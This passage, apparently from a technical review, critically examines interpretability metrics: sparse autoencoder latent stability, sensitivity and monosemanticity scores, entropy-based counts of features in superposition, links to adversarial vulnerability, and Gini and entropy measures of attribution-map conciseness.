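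The researchers then removed four unstable latents from the reconstruction for every stable one, to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. But the unstable latents were not just noise, because together they occupied a similar region of activation space in each SAE, as if the SAEs had different axes for the same region.

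These results don't justify a cut-off of 0.001 per cent. The unstable latents' average frequency is 180 times that cut-off and differs from the stable latents' average by less than a factor of three, so frequency alone would probably distinguish the two groups poorly.

### Does the latent fire when it should?

A latent that fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens might detect every instance of a concept that occurs on 0.1 per cent of them, or half the instances of a concept that is twice as common. Feature sensitivity distinguishes these cases by measuring how often a latent fires on new text that resembles its activating examples.

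In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 passages that activate a latent and ask a language model to write ten more like them. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate the latent. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a vague description can't lower its score.

One study measured the sensitivity of 2,061 latents from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents. Sensitivity is the share of new passages expressing a latent's concept on which the latent fires. It was almost uncorrelated with frequency (−0.06) and weakly correlated with AutoInterp score (0.24). Of the 1,347 latents with an AutoInterp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore have an accurate description of when it fires and still fail to fire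 on most passages that express the concept.

Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blinded check, human annotators judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine activating passages.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given width, sensitivity increased with L0. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency, and absorption would produce both.

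The test can't show whether the lower cut-off is right, because it needs 15 examples of each latent from 2 million tokens. That requirement excludes latents that fire on less than about 0.00075 per cent of tokens, close to the limit in *ContextBench*. The test also excludes latents that often fail to fire on shortened versions of their examples. These two rules removed 79 per cent of the latents in the widest SAEs, so the averages describe the more common and probably simpler latents.

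### What the activating inputs have in common

If two latents each fire equally strongly on four images out of a thousand, they have the same frequency and the same kurtosis. Neither statistic would distinguish a latent that fires on four parrots from one that fires on two parrots and two rulers.

The MonoSemanticity score, from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compares the images in pairs. A separate image model turns each image *n* into a list of numbers $v_n$, called an embedding. The score is the average cosine between embeddings, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly:

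$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m \cos(v_n, v_m)}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose two images of the same object have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and an image of a parrot and an image of a ruler have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The parrot latent then scores 0.9. The mixed latent scores 0.37 because it has two matching pairs and four mismatched ones.

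(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. That would make the score depend heavily on frequency, and the parrot latent would score about 0.00001. The text describes a weighted average, and the reported scores reach 1.00, so the printed formula is probably a slip.)

Pach and colleagues validated the score by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement was 93.5 per cent when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent, little better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one latent is more focused than another. A latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1, so a high score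 may reflect a very narrow latent.

The score also depends on the image model that supplies the embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, but 0.07 in DINOv3, which handles only images. A latent that fired on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3.

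Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses the SAE's own latents to compare images. It treats a latent as active on an image if the latent's activation is above its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If one image activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 1, 2 and 4, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. The idea is that a latent for wings will usually fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire alongside a more varied set.

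Filus and Pokuciński checked the new Tversky score against the MonoSemanticity score. In SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between the two across latents was mostly above 0.75. In those trained on CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also removed the latent most relevant to each image class and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. Across the 18 SAEs for each model, higher average scores went with larger falls. For CLIP, the size of the fall had a correlation of 0.78 with the Tversky score and 0.72 with the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3 and a third model, BLIP2, the MonoSemanticity score had the stronger correlation.

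The Tversky score has its own bias when SAEs differ in *k*, because a smaller *k* can raise the score without making the latents more coherent. Any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent, so their similarity is at least 1/19 (about 0.05) in a TopK SAE with a *k* of 10, but at least 1/127 (about 0.008) with a *k* of 64. Smaller values of *k* also tended to give larger falls in accuracy when only a few latents were removed, which may explain part of the correlation. Latents that always fire together can raise one another's scores too, so the researchers suggest also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary.

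If the inputs have concept labels, researchers can compare a latent's activations across concepts directly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a latent's activations for each of *k* concepts, and average these to get a mixture $\bar{f}$. Their separability score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance:

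$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{f}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

*H* is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A latent that always outputs 1 on sport articles and 3 on business articles gets a score of 1, even though it fires on every article. Counting which concepts activate the latent would miss this difference.

In Gemma-2-2B, the average score on a set of news articles was 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Part of the increase may come from latents that rarely fire. A latent gets the highest score, 1, whenever all of its activations belong to one concept, so a latent that fires only once in the whole dataset would get a 1.

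In a causal test, Fereidouni and colleagues examined whether SAEs make it easier to remove one concept from a model without harming others. SAEs did better than the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons when the method weakened each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, but in only 19 of 40 when the method switched off the relevant units completely. The extra separability therefore helped mainly when the method took activation strength into account.

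A latent that fires on one sports article in ten, and on nothing else, would also get a separability score of 1. Separability, like the MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores, therefore needs a sensitivity test alongside it.

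## Using entropy to count the features in a layer

The scores in the previous section describe one latent at a time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use all the latents of an SAE together to estimate how many features a layer represents. The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations.
2. Add up each latent's activations over a large sample of inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share of the activity, $p_i$.
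3. Compute the effective number from these shares, $F = e^{H(p)}$. Bereska and colleagues call it the number of effective features.
4. Divide *F* by the number of neurons, *N*, to get ψ = *F*/*N*. A value above 1 is their definition of superposition.

The method adds up each latent's activations before computing the entropy, so it can distinguish the earlier tables C and D, whose rows all have the same Gini. The column totals are (1, 1, 1, 1) for C and (4, 0, 0, 0) for D, which give counts of 4 and 1. But a table with a 1 in every position also has a count of 4, because the count depends on how evenly the latents divide the total activity, not on how many fire at once.

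### Features and dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents five features, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Each input contains one feature with a strength of 1, and all five features are equally frequent. An SAE that recovers the features has five latents with equal shares, so *F* is 5 and ψ is 2.5.

The participation ratio of the covariance gives a different answer. The five directions cancel out on average, so the mean activation is zero. With $\theta_k = 2\pi k/5$, the covariance of the two neurons is

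$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \begin{pmatrix} \cos^2\theta_k & \cos\theta_k\sin\theta_k \\ \cos\theta_k\sin\theta_k & \sin^2\theta_k \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are ½, so the participation ratio is $1^2/(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2$. It counts the dimensions in which the activations vary, so it can't exceed the number of neurons, however many features there are. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) uses entropy instead of squares. It defines an effective dimension as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is also 2 for the pentagon.

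Bereska and colleagues describe *F* as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem is about the average length of a message, not the number of neurons. If one of the five features accounts for 90 per cent of the activity and the others for 2.5 per cent each, *F* falls to 1.6 and ψ to 0.8. The layer would then count as free of superposition, even though five directions in a plane have to overlap. So *F* is better understood as the number of features in common use.

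### Tests on toy models

To validate the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model compressed 20 features of differing importance into five neurons, and the models differed in how sparse the features were. The researchers then used an SAE with 40 latents to estimate the superposition from 10,000 activation vectors.

Reference values came from the toy models' weights, which show directly how strongly each model represents each feature. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with these values. An older measure, features per dimension, adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of neurons. It worked well on the toy models' own weights, but on the SAEs' weights it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the correct range was about 1 to 4.

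A correlation of 0.94 shows that the method ranks the models well, but it doesn't show that the counts are right, because doubling every count wouldn't change the correlation. The method also worked less well when the sparsity penalty was very strong or the dictionary was very large or too small.

### How the count depends on the dictionary

Four latents with equal shares give a count of 4. If a wider SAE replaces one of them with two latents that each fire on half of the original's inputs, the shares become ¼, ¼, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the count rises to 4.76, although the network is unchanged. Splitting a latent with share *p* into *k* equal parts adds $p \log k$ to the entropy, which multiplies the count by $k^p$. If all four latents split in two, the count doubles to 8. If two of the original four merge instead, the count falls to 2.83.

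Bereska and colleagues tested whether the feature count keeps growing with the dictionary. They trained SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents on a network with 64 hidden neurons that solved three small logic tasks. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. The plateau is reassuring, but it depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

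A reasonable penalty doesn't always prevent splitting either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower SAE loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty up to about 7. If the 1,000 latents had roughly equal shares, the effective count would be near 1,000.

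A wider dictionary can also find features that a narrower one missed. When Leask and colleagues added the novel latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, the smaller one's squared error fell by about 10 per cent. So if the count rises with width, the increase can come partly from splitting and partly from better coverage.

Some latents barely change with dictionary width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the range of line positions into similar intervals, with only some splitting. The effective count would still include the latents for these intervals as separate features, even though the model is tracking one quantity.

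One possible remedy is to count groups of related latents. Bereska and colleagues tried to find such groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix recording which latents fire together. They gave up because they believed the matrix couldn't have more non-zero eigenvalues than the layer has neurons. That limit applies to the covariance of the neurons, but the matrix for latents can exceed it when the latents are computed with a ReLU. In the pentagon example, the latents fire one at a time, so the matrix of their average products has five equal eigenvalues. The method would still miss the split in the example of four latents, because the two halves never fire together.

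### Counts in trained networks

Bereska and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs that each map 512 activations to 32,768 latents. In one early feed-forward layer, about 21,000 latents fired at least once in the sample. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600 for this layer, or 11 per dimension, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. Counting every latent that fired would give 41 per dimension, so the estimate depends heavily on how much weight rare latents receive.

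Feed-forward layers had the highest counts and attention layers the lowest. Counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again later. These differences between layers are more informative than the absolute counts because all the SAEs had the same width, though differences in L0 could still affect them.

Other experiments used small networks whose tasks are well understood:

- Transformers that reverse or sort short sequences had 12 and 10 effective features respectively. When the researchers compressed the models into fewer dimensions, ψ rose to about 1 and then stopped, and further compression damaged performance. This fits the theory of superposition, since the features in such tasks are probably active too often to share dimensions.
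- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that the network stores each feature redundantly across several neurons and so has room for fewer features.
- In a network learning addition modulo 53, the count fell sharply when the network went from memorising its examples to solving new ones.

The sequence tasks are the best evidence that *F* can be meaningful as an absolute count. As the number of dimensions decreased, *F* began to fall only once the two were about equal, which was also when performance began to decline. Bereska and colleagues still recommend using the measure mainly for comparisons.

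### Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

Superposition might help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network fail. If many features overlap slightly with a target feature, an attacker can activate each of them a little, and the interference adds up. Ordinary inputs rarely do this because few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks when superposition formed. They predicted that making a network robust would require removing superposition.

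The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small classifiers with more classes than dimensions, so the class directions had to overlap. For a linear network with encoder $W_e$ and output directions *w*, the most efficient way to favour class *k* over class *j* is to change the input in proportion to

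$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by gradient search had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random changes. Attacks made for one network worked on others more often when the networks' features were arranged similarly, with success rates rising from 5 to 98 per cent. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. Superposition was therefore enough to cause vulnerability in this setting, but Stevinson and colleagues don't consider it necessary in general.

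Studies disagree about whether adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it did in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Features in the ordinary models interfered about twice as much as in the robust ones. In the image classifier ResNet-18, where the true features are unknown, they used SAE reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. More robust versions had lower error at the same L0, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

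Bereska and colleagues used the effective count instead. They trained several kinds of image classifier against attacks of increasing strength, then trained a separate SAE on each layer, with four latents per neuron and an L1 penalty of 0.1.

| Network or task | Change in the count after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | rises, to as much as twice the original |
| Ten classes | falls, by up to 60% |
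| One hidden layer, 8 units | falls whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | rises even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | falls, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | rises, to as much as four times the original |

The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while a network with little spare capacity prunes features. The trends were statistically clear, but some feature counts rose under mild adversarial training and fell under stronger training, which the researchers could not explain.

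These results are good evidence against a universal fall in the effective count, but weaker evidence against the vulnerability hypothesis. The count doesn't measure how much features interfere, and two layers with the same ψ can arrange their features differently. Gorton and Lewis found that robust toy models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

A fixed L1 penalty can also bias the comparison. If adversarial training doubled all the activations in a layer, the same penalty would be half as strong relative to them. More weak latents would then stay active, and the count could rise without any new features. Comparing the networks at the same L0 would reduce this problem.

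The two ResNet-18 results may not conflict, because a robust network could use more features overall but fewer on each input. Reconstruction error at a fixed L0 depends largely on how many features each input contains, while the effective count adds up activity over all inputs.

### How many features are active at once

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, had earlier tried to measure the number of features in a single input. They also wanted to check whether activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume. They learned a dictionary by sparse coding, with a loss like that of an SAE, and compared four ways of measuring the sparsity of the coefficients:

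- L0
- the final value of the loss
- the average coefficient norm, which is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one, with both averaged over inputs
- the normalised loss, which is the average coefficient norm plus a term for reconstruction error.

If three features are equally active, the average coefficient norm is 3. Adding a fourth feature with a coefficient one hundredth as large raises the norm only to 3.01, but raises L0 from 3 to 4.

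In tests on artificial activations with 1,024 known features in 256 dimensions, the average coefficient norm and the normalised loss closely matched the true number of active features, weighted by strength, up to about 20. Beyond that, they levelled off. L0 overestimated the number.

Deng and colleagues then compared the sparse data with three kinds of data without sparse features: Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise rescaled to have heavy tails, and vectors whose coordinates were each randomly 1 or −1. The same two measures clearly separated the sparse data from all three. L0 did not do this reliably for the heavy-tailed noise, nor did the final loss for the Gaussian noise.

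Word embeddings from BERT, GPT-2 and other language models had a much lower normalised loss than Gaussian noise. In four small BERT models, activations were sparsest in the first and last layers. The lower loss is evidence of structure, but plain Gaussian noise is a weak baseline because it varies equally in every direction. Activations that varied mostly in a few directions would also have a low normalised loss, even without sparse features. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the embeddings would be a stricter test.

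Later work suggests that activations are only partly sparse. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Engels and colleagues divide an SAE's reconstruction error into unlearned features, a dense component, and errors the SAE introduces. The size of the dense component is uncertain because the method assumes that the errors the SAE introduces can't be predicted linearly from the activations.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the question "how many features does a model have?" needs to be more specific. The number of features a layer can store may differ from the number one decoder can read or the number the network can compute with. To show that a layer has more readable features than dimensions, researchers would need a list of features, a type of decoder and an acceptable error. Shi and colleagues know of no trained network for which anyone has reported such a count.

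### When counts are comparable

Effective counts are most useful for comparing layers or networks measured under the same conditions. The SAEs should match in type, number of latents and L0, and the inputs should be the same wherever possible.

The type of SAE matters because different SAEs can assign different strengths to the same features. Suppose two equally frequent features have strengths of 1 and 3, which gives an effective number of 1.75. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 subtracts 0.5 from each strength and lowers the effective number to 1.57. A TopK SAE with the same directions would leave it at 1.75.

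Width matters because the count can't exceed the number of latents. ψ could reach 64 for the Pythia SAEs, which had 64 latents per dimension, but only 4 in the adversarial experiments. So a ψ of 11 for a Pythia layer and 2 for an image classifier would not show that the language model has more superposition.

An SAE with the wrong L0 can mix features, so matching L0 makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make either count correct. Even at the same L0, one SAE may reconstruct its layer much less accurately than the other, so its count leaves out more of the layer. Researchers should report the reconstruction error beside the count and repeat the comparison with several dictionary widths and random seeds. If one layer has the higher count at every width, the difference is less likely to come from splitting.

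## Comparing attribution maps by Gini and entropy

An attribution map scores every part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, for how much it contributed to a network's output. Different methods can produce very different maps for the same network and image, so benchmarks grade the maps on several criteria. One is conciseness, meaning that only a few parts have substantial scores. The reasoning is that people find short explanations easier to understand. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a customer or regulator who wants to know, in simple terms, why a model made a particular loan decision.

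Three measures of conciseness have become standard:

- *Sparseness* is the Gini coefficient of the absolute attributions, as Chalasani and colleagues defined it. A higher value means a more concise map.
- *Complexity*, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), is the entropy of the parts' shares of the total absolute attribution. A lower value means a more concise map. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of parts gives a normalised version that runs from 0 to 1.
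- *Effective complexity* comes from Nguyen and Martínez's *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020). Researchers usually compute it as the number of parts whose absolute attribution exceeds a threshold.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) used all three in a benchmark of 17 attribution methods. The benchmark included only scores already available in widely used software libraries.

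### Adversarial training and sparse maps

Chalasani and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training also makes attributions more concise. Their main attribution method was integrated gradients. It compares the input *x* with a baseline *u* that stands for missing information, often a black image. The attribution of feature *i* is

$$(x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl(u + \alpha(x-u)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

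The integrated gradients attribution of a feature is the difference between the feature and its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient of the output *F* with respect to that feature along a straight line from the baseline *u* to the input *x*. In a one-layer network with weights *w*, the attribution is proportional to $(x_i - u_i)w_i$, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

Adversarial training tends to make the weights of such a network sparse. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the most damaging attack moves each feature by ε in the direction that hurts the correct answer. This lowers the margin for that answer by $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$. Training against the attack therefore discourages a large L1 norm, much as an L1 penalty on the weights does, and features only weakly related to the label tend to lose their weight.

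The table shows how much each kind of training raised the average Gini of integrated gradients, compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | L1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

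On the two tabular datasets, where the models had one layer, the two kinds of training had similar effects, as the calculation suggests. On images, which needed deeper networks, adversarial training raised the Gini much more, and the one-layer theory doesn't explain why. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 4.7 percentage points.

The attribution method stayed the same while the training changed, so this result reflects a difference between the networks. Adversarial training may have made the image classifiers rely on fewer pixels, but a higher Gini alone doesn't show that they did.

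### Concise maps that may be wrong

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used. Researchers usually test this by removing or restoring parts of the input in order of attribution and measuring how the output changes. The three conciseness scores don't involve the network. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a map that marks one random pixel has a Gini of 0.99998, an entropy of 0 and an effective complexity of 1, which are the best scores any map that isn't blank can get.

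A poor choice of baseline can also make a map look concise. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) aims to explain why a classifier chose one class over another, such as why it read a digit as 0 and not 6. It uses a generative network to make a baseline that is a realistic 6 but stays as close as possible to the original 0. The usual black baseline can't show the full difference between the two digits, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, $x_i - u_i$, which is zero wherever the image is already black. A stroke that the 6 has and the 0 lacks therefore gets no attribution.

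The average Gini on MNIST was 0.909 with the black baseline, almost as high as the 0.919 with GANMEX. Shih and colleagues suspected that the maps made with the black baseline looked sparse because that baseline hid key features. They didn't test this directly, but results on other datasets are consistent with it. On photographs of house numbers, which have coloured backgrounds, the Gini was 0.606 with the black baseline and 0.783 with GANMEX.

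The same experiments included expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. This method averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the training data. On all three image datasets, its maps had a lower Gini than those from integrated gradients with GANMEX baselines, but did better on a faithfulness test that changes one feature at a time. On a second faithfulness test, which altered the 100 highest-scoring features together, the more concise GANMEX maps did better on two of the three datasets.

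*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes a case where conciseness seems to be the wrong goal. The paper studies classifiers that recognise land cover in satellite and aerial images, and one of the images was almost entirely forest. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls, highlighted the forest fairly evenly, with a Gini of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, highlighted a small area, with a Gini of 0.47.

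(The formula printed in the paper contains an extra factor of *D* − 1 in the denominator, where *D* is the number of pixels. That would limit the score to 1/*D*, so the reported values must come from the usual formula.)

Klotz and colleagues call the compact map misleading because the forest covers nearly the whole image. They are judging the map by what the classifier should have used. If the classifier had recognised the forest from one distinctive patch, the compact map would have been the faithful one.

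The Gini of an attribution map depends on the size of the object. A map that marks every pixel of an object equally, and nothing else, has a Gini equal to the share of the image outside the object. The Gini is 0.1 for a forest that covers 90 per cent of the image and 0.95 for a ship that covers 5 per cent, although both maps mark the object exactly. An average Gini over images with objects of different sizes therefore partly measures object size.

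Klotz and colleagues compared five attribution methods on three datasets. Occlusion had the lowest Gini on all three, but the highest average score on one faithfulness test. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline back through the network, had the highest Gini on all three and tied for the best average on another test. So the Gini did not reliably predict faithfulness in either direction. The faithfulness tests also have a weakness on images of forest, because removing a few pixels hardly affects the classifier when the rest of the forest is still visible.

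Klotz and colleagues also tested how reliable the scores are. A reliable score should stay about the same after a small disturbance to the input or the network, but change after one large enough to alter the prediction. On a scale where 1 is ideal, entropy got 0.63 and the Gini 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the best of the ten scores, which measures a map's stability. On the dataset that includes the forest image, both conciseness scores did badly mainly because they changed too little after large disturbances.

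The benchmark by Klein and colleagues gives the clearest example of conciseness without faithfulness. On images, LRP ranked first of the 17 methods on all three conciseness scores, but between 11th and 16th on ten of the 11 faithfulness tests. Klein and colleagues explain that LRP assigns importance to a very small set of pixels and leaves out others that matter.

### Resolution

The number of pixels in a map can change its entropy even if the picture looks the same. Suppose a map has two parts with attributions of 3 and 1. A finer resolution might split each part into two identical pixels, giving (3, 3, 1, 1).

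| | (3, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The Gini stays the same because it satisfies the Cloning criterion. If each part becomes *m* pixels, the entropy rises by log *m*, and the normalised entropy becomes

$$\frac{H + \log m}{\log N + \log m}$$

which approaches 1 as *m* grows, unless the map has only one part. Some attribution methods produce a coarse grid and then enlarge it to the size of the image. If a 7 × 7 grid has a normalised entropy of 0.80, copying each cell into a block of 32 × 32 pixels raises it to 0.93.

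Effective complexity can rise or fall when the input is divided into finer parts. With a threshold of 2, the count is 1 for (3, 1) and rises to 2 if each part keeps the original amount, giving (3, 3, 1, 1). But many methods make the attributions add up to the change in the output, so the finer parts have to share the original amounts. Split evenly, the map becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the count falls to 0.

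The Gini is guaranteed to stay the same at a finer resolution only if the finer map copies each coarse value exactly. A finer map can also show detail that a coarse one averages away. Suppose the four pixels behind (3, 1) are (6, 0, 1, 1). Averaging them in pairs lowers the Gini from 0.56 to 0.25 and raises the normalised entropy from 0.53 to 0.81, so the coarse map is less concise by both measures. But the ordinary entropy falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so by that measure the coarse map is more concise.

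Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DocXEval* when they compared methods that explain how networks read documents. Some methods score whole words and patches of the page, which leads to lower complexity scores, while others score every pixel and every number that represents a word. For a fair comparison, the team added up the fine-grained scores within each word or patch before evaluating the maps.

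### Positive and negative attributions

Attributions can be negative, which means a part counted against the output. The Gini formula doesn't work for lists with negative values. For (5, −5, 1), the differences are large but the total is only 1, so the formula gives 6.67, far outside its normal range. Taking absolute values gives (5, 5, 1), which has a Gini of 0.24.

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between support and opposition and hides cancellation. In the example, the first two parts cancel out, and the third accounts for the whole change in the output. If the first two parts belong to the same word, adding their signed scores, as Saifullah and colleagues do, gives word scores of (0, 1). The Gini is then 0.5, and only the second word appears to matter.

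The sum is useful for measuring the effect of the whole word, and the separate scores are useful when only half of the word might change. Image studies face the same choice when they combine the red, green and blue scores for each pixel. Klotz and colleagues add the signed scores, so a pixel with +5 for red and −5 for green appears unimportant. Papers therefore need to state whether they took absolute values before or after adding.

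### Disagreement between the scores

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared six attribution methods, including their own, ERIG, on six image classifiers. ERIG and another method, IDGI, both follow a path from a baseline to the image and divide each change in the output among the pixels. IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared gradients, while ERIG applies a softmax to the squared gradients, with a temperature that controls how concentrated the shares are.

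These results are for one network, ResNet101. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches the object. The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence returns as pixels reappear in order of attribution. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Gini | Normalised entropy | Overlap | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.83 | 0.891 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
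| ERIG | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.997 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

ERIG's attribution maps were the most concentrated on all six networks when measured by entropy. By Gini, IDGI's maps were the most concentrated on five networks, and ERIG's ranked second or third on all six.

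This disagreement probably comes mainly from the inputs to the two scores rather than their formulas. Myana and colleagues explain that they computed entropy on a greyscale version of each map and the Gini on a different visualisation. These inputs must have been quite different, because a normalised entropy of 0.998 means that a map is almost uniform. For a map of 224 × 224 pixels, that would limit the Gini to about 0.12, but the table gives 0.70 for integrated gradients.

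One possible cause is that the greyscale version shows an attribution of zero as mid-grey, which would add a constant to every pixel. If one pixel out of 100 has an attribution of 127 and the rest have 0, the Gini is 0.99 and the normalised entropy is 0. Adding 128 to every pixel changes the Gini to 0.01 and the normalised entropy to 0.999.

A similar problem may affect some of the GANMEX results. For MNIST with a black baseline, Shih and colleagues report a Gini of 0.909 for integrated gradients and 0.047 for DeepLIFT. Both methods give zero attribution to black pixels, which make up about four fifths of an average MNIST image, so both should have a Gini of at least about 0.8. The reported gap probably comes from how the maps were prepared, so it is not good evidence that DeepLIFT gives diffuse explanations.

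The independent checks in the table also disagree. IDGI had the lowest overlap on every network, and Myana and colleagues conclude that it concentrates attribution in a few spikes caused by irregular gradients. But spikes lower the overlap score wherever they are, because the score is computed by dividing each map by its largest value and counting the pixels above a series of thresholds. A few extreme pixels push the rest below every threshold. A map with only ten bright pixels, all inside an object of 10,000 pixels, would have an overlap of 0.001. On the insertion test, IDGI did about as well as ERIG on most networks, while SmoothGrad, which often had the second-best overlap, came last on all six.

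The insertion test can't be used to decide how concentrated a map should be either, because it uses only the order of the attributions. For example, squaring the attributions (3, 1) gives (9, 1), which raises the Gini from 0.25 to 0.40 but leaves the order, and therefore the insertion score, unchanged. Some of IDGI's concentration may come from its use of squared gradients.

When Myana and colleagues varied ERIG's temperature, faithfulness and overlap were both best at an intermediate setting of about 3. Lower temperatures concentrated the attribution on fewer pixels and made both scores worse.

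### Where the pixels are

Scrambling the pixels of a map doesn't change its Gini or entropy. A 10 × 10 square of highlighted pixels gets the same scores as 100 highlighted pixels scattered across the image, although most people would find the square much easier to take in.

This may explain an odd result in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues. Methods such as Grad-CAM, which highlight broad regions, ranked as less concise than LRP, which picks out individual pixels, even though the team thought the broad regions looked more localised and less noisy. They note that researchers first presented the three scores on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suspect that the scores don't work well for larger ones. They recommend developing new measures or asking people directly.

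The three scores agreed closely on images, but this doesn't make them valid, since all three ignore position. They agreed less on other data. On three-dimensional medical scans, two of the scores ranked one method second, while the other ranked it twelfth.

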